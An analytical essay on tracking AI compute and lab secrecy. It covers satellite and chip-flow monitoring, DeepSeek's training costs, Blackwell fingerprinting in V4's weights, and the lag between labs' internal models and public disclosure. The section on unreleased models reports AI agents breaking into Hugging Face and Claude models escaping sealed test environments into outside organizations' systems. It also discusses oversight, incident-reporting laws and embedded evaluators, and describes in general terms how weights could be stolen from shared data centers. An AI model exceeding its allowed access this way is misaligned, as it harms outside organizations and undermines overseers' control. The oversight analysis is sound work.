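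ChinaTalk doubts that China can use this rented capacity for large training runs, because the distance causes delays. One reader disagreed, and seems to be right. The chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, but an extra fraction of a second hardly matters to an engineer in Beijing waiting for a message from Malaysia. The reader thought rules against sending Chinese users' data overseas were a bigger obstacle.

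Satellites are somewhat more useful for smuggled chips, because analysts can estimate the power of the Chinese buildings where those chips end up. But Epoch AI can only assume that the Ulanqab site fills its 221 MW with Huawei chips, and it labels ByteDance's ownership of them "speculative". At Colossus 2's efficiency, 221 MW could run about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the figure Epoch lists for the site. There is no sign that the site uses Nvidia chips on that scale, but the satellite images would look the same if it did.

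Documents can reveal details that images don't, such as which chips a data center is meant to use. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Bloomberg found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 Chinese data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. These plans don't prove that anyone has obtained the chips.

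### The view from Beijing

A Chinese analyst studying the United States has an easier job, because they can sit in Beijing and legally read the same utility statements, permits and court filings that exposed the power supply of Colossus 2.

Academic researchers have already compiled a list of American data centers that would be a good start for an intelligence file. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) collected details of 403 very large sites, including their locations and estimated power use, to measure pollution.

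The public record contains much less about what the sites are doing. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that the final version of the study estimated they used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year, depending on how hard they were running. Operators rarely disclose their actual use, and Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* notes that no federal body tracks it. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley complained that policymakers were "operating in the dark", so Chinese intelligence may know almost as much about the sites' actual use as Congress does.

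The list also goes out of date quickly. It covers sites operating between May 2024 and April 2025, but the study appeared in November 2026. At the recent rate of growth, the record for a single site's power would have more than tripled by then.

China also publishes useful records, though fewer. Epoch AI learned from a local government announcement that the fourth AI building at Horinger had passed a completion check around 23 September. The 76 percent occupancy rate also came from a report. An agency that relied only on satellites would have missed both.

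### The server next door

Someone who wants to know what runs inside a data center can also rent space in it. Many companies keep their servers in shared buildings, called colocation data centers. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that these make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of computing capacity. American and Chinese companies may have servers inches apart, and landlords rarely tell one tenant who the others are.

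Shah and Feldman describe two ways to spy from inside a shared data center. A tenant or maintenance worker with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component for one that sends data elsewhere. A tenant could also use flaws in the shared software, the chips or the cooling controls to get into another tenant's system. A model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, since anyone who had them could run the model without paying to train it.

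The article describes an opportunity to steal weights this way but gives no case of anyone doing it. The largest training sites are also less exposed, because one company often controls all the chips in a building. But once a model is finished, its developer copies the weights to other data centers to serve customers. A model trained at a guarded site in Texas could therefore end up in a shared building in Kuala Lumpur, where American regulators have little authority.

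### Five indicators and their warning times

Besides spying inside the building, an agency could watch for several signs of a new AI project. The lead times below are estimates based on the examples that follow. Each is the time between when a sign appears and when the chips start work.

| Indicator | Possible inference | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Where the site is and how large it could become | One to two years |
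| Power and cooling equipment | How many megawatts the site can use | A few months |
| Chip flows | How much computing the site or country could have | About four months from sale, longer for factory orders |
| Hiring | Where a company plans to operate, and sometimes what it plans to do | Probably months |
| A halt in publications | That researchers have joined a secret project | Unknown, possibly years |

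Researchers have already used the first three on Chinese sites. Horinger's first AI building opened 20 months after workers began clearing the land, and Ulanqab's took about 15 months. Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, took less than a year to build the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. An agency would have some extra time during the training run.

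Cooling equipment gives less warning because it goes in late. Epoch AI typically allows three months between a building's completion and its first use. Galaxy also lacks the usual central chiller plants, so an analyst who looks only for chillers might miss part of its cooling.

Chip flows can give an agency earlier warning if it notices them. A Chinese company acting for Huawei got the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to produce about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts their combined computing power at about 1 million H100s. That is twelve times Horinger's computing power, and satellite images of the packages leaving the factory could not have revealed it.

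There is less evidence that agencies can learn much from hiring. In 2026 DeepSeek advertised for a senior data center engineer in Ulanqab, which analysts took as a hint that it was building there, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Bloomberg also reported a planned gigawatt site. The advertisement gave the location but little information about the site's purpose. People familiar with the project said that at least 160,000 Huawei chips planned there were for inference, according to TechNode (2026), although a site of that size could easily be mistaken for a training site.

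Flerov noticed the missing physics papers more than three years before the first atomic bomb. An agency could watch for a similar halt in AI papers, but there seems to be no public example of an agency doing this successfully.

### What governments disclose

China publishes national totals for AI computing. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), it announced at a 2025 conference that it had reached 788 exaflops by June, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and the announced total is equal to about 800,000 H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official speech with a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year. If this was also in 16-bit arithmetic, it comes to 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for chips inside China.

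That is a useful check, but it isn't fully independent if both rely on some of the same chipmakers' figures. Official numbers can also be hard to interpret. Horinger's authorities report 146,000 petaflops of AI computing (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), but ABC Color doesn't give the number format. The figure would equal about 148,000 H100s for the whole district if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but 74,000 if it refers to 8-bit, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone.

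The American government has said more about the information it wants than about what it already has. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train AI models on their servers. This would have helped show how much computing Chinese companies rent, which is the hardest thing to learn from satellite images. Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead, along with a January 2025 rule on where companies could store model weights. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a measure against Chinese equipment in American data centers, to avoid antagonizing Beijing. ChinaTalk could only hope that the government had a better, secret estimate of China's computing.

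The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, openly tracks 93 large "AI factories" in satellite images and estimates that their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency does this to forecast electricity demand, but a military analyst would want many of the same measurements.

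### Idle chips and overlooked ones

An agency can overestimate a rival by counting every data center as a working AI project. Local governments in China have competed to build data centers, often before there were customers, and many now stand idle, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defense think tank. The Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that China's computing centers used less than 30 percent of their chip capacity on average. It isn't clear whether most chips were switched off or running well below full speed, but either way the centers did much less computing than their size suggests.

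Announcements can cause the same mistake. In August 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Galaxy had been "completed and put into operation", with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, whose researchers visited in September, described a first stage of 120 MW and a plan for up to 800 MW by the end of 2027. An analyst who took the newspaper's figure as current capacity would have overestimated it by a factor of 17.

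A rival without giant sites may still be able to build a strong model. China has no site close to the size of Colossus 2, but it may not need one. A more efficient method, stolen weights or chips in Malaysia could make up for part of the gap.

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. An agency can check again for vapor and moving fans, watch whether the owner adds more cooling, or find a report on occupancy, as Epoch AI did. By then, however, its government may have started an expensive race in response to halls that are empty. An agency that underestimates a rival may not discover the mistake until the rival's model appears, because it has no reason to look more closely at a building it considers unimportant. To discover it sooner, the agency needs other evidence of how good the rival's models are.

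That evidence mostly comes from people. Tech Buzz China reported that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. That is at most about 12,000 H100-equivalents, the figure if all the chips are 910Cs. Horinger could hold six allocations of that size.

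## Why did DeepSeek surprise the world if compute can be counted?

DeepSeek is an AI company that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Over about a week in January 2025, investors around the world learned that it could build models close to the best American ones, apparently on a tiny budget. Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value in a day. The most important of these models had already been public for a month.

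### From a technical report to a market fall

DeepSeek released that model, V3, in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the training run had cost $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason step by step before answering.

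By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in value that day, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025), or $589 billion, nearly 17 percent, according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025). Nolan (2025) reported that morning in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia’s AI dominance* that DeepSeek's model could run on less advanced chips, and that investors seemed to doubt AI companies still needed Nvidia's best ones.

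People who followed the field closely were much less surprised. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates* that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been covering DeepSeek for months. High-Flyer, which spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, used a new method that cut the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93 percent, and many leading American labs noticed. DeepSeek also let the public try a preview of R1 in November 2024. After the market fall, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 should have made people take notice a month earlier, and that Anthropic certainly had.

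### A training run of about 3 megawatts

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, so

2,788,000 / 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

Epoch AI's figures for the first Colossus imply roughly 1.4 kW of IT power per H100. At that rate, DeepSeek's cluster needed just under 3 MW, or about 3.5 MW with cooling. That is well below the 10 MW or so at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

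Some people doubted that DeepSeek had really used so few chip-hours, but the number is easy to check roughly. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many specialized parts, and only a few of the parts work on any given piece of text. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

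6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a sixth of GPT-4's total. To finish in the reported time, the chips had to reach only 17 percent of their theoretical 8-bit speed, so the claim doesn't depend on exceptional engineering. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is also close to the reported figure. These checks can't prove the number. Anyone can download V3 and count its weights, but as Amodei notes, outsiders can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

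### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out failed attempts, salaries and the cost of owning the machines. DeepSeek used one of its R1 models to train V3 to reason better, but the report lists only $10,000 for that last stage of training, which can't include the cost of making the R1 model.

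Patel and colleagues say that treating the $6 million as the total cost is like mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. Developing V2's memory-saving method alone took a team several months. They note that the R1 paper gave no figure for computation, and suspect that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. Amodei thought that turning V3 into R1 was probably very cheap, which would mean DeepSeek had less to hide.

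Many news stories compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. A fairer comparison is with the cost of one of their training runs, and Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. The American models were about a year old and, by his estimate, matching them would take about twice as much computation as matching V3. A model at V3's level should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American ones, and he concludes that V3 was on trend at best.

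Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, and he doesn't give Sonnet's exact cost. V3 looks more impressive against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. Llama came out five months earlier, and a fourfold yearly improvement would explain less than a factor of two over that time. But Llama used all its weights for every token, which made it unusually expensive to train. V3 was an advance in efficiency, though a much smaller one than the headlines suggested.

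### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek confirmed only the 2,048 H800s it used for V3. But it promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips in its job advertisements, which suggests a far larger fleet. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that it had around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, shared with High-Flyer and partly spread across different locations. Their estimate included about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, which DeepSeek was still ordering. They based it on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, which the company sells, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

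Amodei used the same estimate, so he doesn't confirm it independently. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and later corrected this to a mix of Hopper chips, adding that it didn't change the situation much. Measured by computing power, it changes a lot. ChinaTalk's figures, given earlier, make an H20 worth about 0.15 of an H100, so the fleet comes to

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 ≈ 24,500 H100-equivalents

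or about a quarter of what xAI had at the first Colossus in September 2024. Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much more short of computing than American companies therefore looks too strong. The origin of the chips is also disputed. The United States had never allowed exports of H100s to China, so any that DeepSeek owned were probably smuggled, but Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules.

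### Would watching data centers have helped?

In January 2025, people were surprised by how little computation DeepSeek's V3 needed, how close a Chinese company was to the frontier, and how much Nvidia's shares were worth.

Better monitoring could not have predicted V3's efficiency. An inspector inside the building with a perfect meter would have recorded a 57-day run with a sixth of GPT-4's computation, and would probably have expected a model worse than GPT-4. DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of each operation, which a meter can't measure. The best warning was the V2 paper, which described much of the method and was free to read.

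A full count of DeepSeek's chips would have helped a little in judging how close the company was to the frontier. It would have shown that DeepSeek was a serious AI developer rather than a hedge fund's side project. But DeepSeek would have ranked far behind the American companies by chip count, and an analyst who trusted that ranking would have been even more surprised by V3. Testing DeepSeek's earlier models was cheaper and more informative than counting its chips.

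A public estimate showing that DeepSeek had hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips might have calmed some investors by making a $6 million competitor harder to believe in. I doubt it would have helped much, since investors had already overlooked a sentence in the V3 report saying what the $5.576 million excluded. Satellite images were more useful for testing the belief that AI companies would now buy fewer chips, though they couldn't have disproved it on the day of the fall. Construction over the following year and a half showed that it was wrong, as the record for power at a single site kept doubling about every ten months.

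Amodei made a better argument for counting chips. He accepted that a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases, but thought it would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips. If that is right, monitoring could miss a company that catches up cheaply but still find the few able to lead. V3 fits this argument, since Amodei judged it close to American models seven to ten months older. The argument is less reassuring if a model a few months behind the leaders can do serious harm.

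### V4 and the missing Blackwells

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 in two versions. According to NVIDIA, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

This time a senior American official spoke before the release, telling Reuters in February that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to export to China. The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia but wouldn't say how the government knew, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

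The first published technical evidence came from V4's weights, which former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined in November 2026 for Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a program fills a model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a starting number called a seed and splits the work among the chip's processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Hopper chips have 132 cores, while Blackwells have 148 or 152. Training changes most of the values but barely touches some, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data.

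DePue searched for the seed and number of cores that would reproduce these leftover values. For V4-Flash, he then tried that combination on a real Blackwell chip, which exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of them. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

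This is strong evidence about the chips that started V4-Flash's training, but it doesn't show which chips did the rest or where they were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that Chinese companies can apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally. The evidence for V4-Pro is weaker because DePue didn't test it on a physical chip, and two days after publication the public code still lacked its data, according to Báo Mới's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Huawei's chips may have played a smaller part in DeepSeek's work. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described their use in refining a DeepSeek model, but added that Chinese chips still struggled with training.

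DePue's best estimate is that V4-Pro's training run used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, within a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. At about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, that is 4 to 5 MW, or about 12.5 MW at the upper end of the range. So even V4-Pro may have been too small for satellites to find, and nobody could have picked it out from above if DeepSeek ran it inside a larger data center. DePue's method reveals more about such a run than a satellite image would, but it works only after the developer has finished the model and published its weights.

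### Four months behind

The easiest way to measure the gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish open-weight models, while the leading American models are closed. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

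*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on machine-learning tasks, found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months. But similar test scores don't always mean similar usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

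Epoch's scores also show that training computation can be a poor predictor of ability when methods differ. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5, and Grok 4, released five months earlier, scored 147.4. By Epoch's estimates, V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 percent of Grok 4's total. The contrast looks extreme because Grok 4 was inefficient, and Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's computation speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still about 16 times as much as V3.2.

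Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may come from other companies' computing. In distillation, a developer trains a new model using an older one's answers or judgments. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of using their models this way, and the American official thought V4 had probably relied on distillation too. If so, DeepSeek's small runs depended partly on much larger ones at American sites, and a count of its own chips would miss them. Distillation would also help explain how DeepSeek stays close behind the American companies, though it wouldn't show that DeepSeek could overtake them.

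The four-month figure compares release dates. If an American company finishes a model six months before releasing it, its real lead is longer than the index shows.

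## How far can a lab's unreleased models run ahead of what is known outside?

Developers can test a model well before they release it, using any of the copies, called checkpoints, that they save throughout training. After the main training run, they train the model further to act as an assistant, look for dangerous abilities, and often let their own staff use it for weeks. They release it to customers last, if they release it at all, and none of these steps changes how the site looks from above.

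### How long the gaps have been

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Early signs during training suggested unusual ability, so for the first time Anthropic's staff spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before letting the whole company use it. Widespread internal use began on 24 February. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work.

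During those six weeks, the most capable model covered in Anthropic's latest public risk report was the older Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who read the report in March would not have learned about the newer model.

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is harder to date. OpenAI announced a result from it in September 2026 and published 722 of the model's manuscripts on 6 October. There seems to be no public date for its training or first internal use, so outsiders can't calculate the full gap. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians can verify those proofs without access to the model. But the finished proofs don't show how often the model failed or how much computing it used.

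In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July was the first public sign of what the agents could do. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the break-in, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates its independent investigation to 26 August in its *Featured Research*.

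On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, one of them internal, had got into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests dating back to April. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

More unreleased models became public knowledge on 5 November, when METR published a study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with the months their training finished. The table gives the shortest and longest gaps those months allow.

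| Case | Event inside the company (2026) | Public disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February | 7 April | 42 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training finished in July | 5 November | 97–127 days |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training finished in August–September | 5 November | 36–96 days |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training finished in September–October | 5 November | 5–65 days |
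| OpenAI's mathematics model | No public date | September; manuscripts on 6 October | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Break-in began on 11 July | Break-in, 16 July; METR's report, 26 August | 5 and 46 days |

The gaps start from different events, so they aren't strictly comparable. They also matter more when progress is fast. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. For Model 2, that gives

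97 to 127 days × 1.9 ≈ 184 to 241 days

or six to eight months of progress at the old rate. Outsiders were probably missing less than that, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and gave them something newer to test. But a rival four months behind Anthropic's releases could be seven or eight months behind its best internal model.

### Faster progress in the same buildings

The 1.9 estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over 11 weeks, METR examined training records, computing data and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It compared the scores using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Overall, METR judged that there was a rough doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been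 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, so even a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would not have revealed it.

Outsiders could have seen some of the speed-up in the released models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The two estimates are close, though, given how uncertain both are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have taken Mythos for a single jump in otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend.

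The measurement has other weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index also favors tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

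Still, the result surprised some of the best-informed people outside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Could a lab automate its research unseen?

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, warned that a company's unreleased models could advance beyond what outsiders know about. AI companies have good reason to use their best models on their own research first. If those models help build better ones, which then do more of the research, each round could go faster than the last. A company could go through several rounds before releasing a new product. Apollo feared that a model with harmful goals could influence its successors during that time, or that a few people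 could gain enormous power before any government noticed.

This is close to Yudkowsky's foom, except that it takes place in a large company whose buildings everyone can see.

Anthropic's figures suggested that such a process had begun but was still limited. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude was "leading" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings behind the estimate. It found no sustained doubling of its pace of development.

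A share of 26 percent wouldn't double the pace by itself. Suppose the share measures working time, Claude does its part instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The most the company could gain is

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude would have to take over half the work to double the pace this way, so the larger speed-up that METR found must have come partly from elsewhere. Interviews suggest that some of it came from AI helping people with their own tasks. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps in this way and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

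The doubled pace METR reported in November doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic found in September. METR had newer models to study, its margin of error is wide, and a pace can double before anyone can tell whether it will last. But the difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one year as a threshold for automated research. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview didn't cross that threshold, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have already crossed it.

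In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

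Apollo was therefore right that research could speed up in ways outsiders would struggle to see. So far outsiders have been only months behind, and people still direct most of the research. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

Outsiders also learned about the acceleration only because Anthropic gave METR access, and they have to take much of it on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*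 (2026). His argument is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could make the same argument.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly addressing companies' internal use of their models. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so state officials may learn about an internal model months before the public does, or the public may never hear of it. The law also requires a public report on each new model, but the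 report is due only when the company makes the model available to others.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not meet either definition.

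Other states have taken up the subject, including Illinois in SB 315 and New York in the RAISE Act. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's rules start at a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it, which can be well before release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also give regulators a safety report by the time they put such a model on the market. But most of these duties apply only if the company offers the model in Europe, so they may not cover a model that only its own staff use.

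Labs usually publish system cards when they release a model. The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic published for a model it wasn't making generally available. Anthropic's policy extends its regular risk reports to internal models, but only if the company itself decides that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Lawsuits can force labs to disclose more. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case produces records of the other incidents, the public may learn how typical the July break-in was.

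### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators inside Anthropic access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The case for this is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. Such a test couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

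In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports.

Anthropic has since kept much of its promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove some information, such as customer data and certain details of model design. This arrangement is separate from the study METR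 published in November, which began earlier and let Anthropic redact much more.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was more questionable. It picked Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and it pays for the work itself. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has some experience of what unreleased models can do.

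OpenAI moved more slowly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking the company's rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

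The assessors have less access than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

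Apollo Research has the broadest assignment on internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, checking training, testing and internal deployment for signs that models try to undermine human control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), if an employee tells the team something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. They can at least reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

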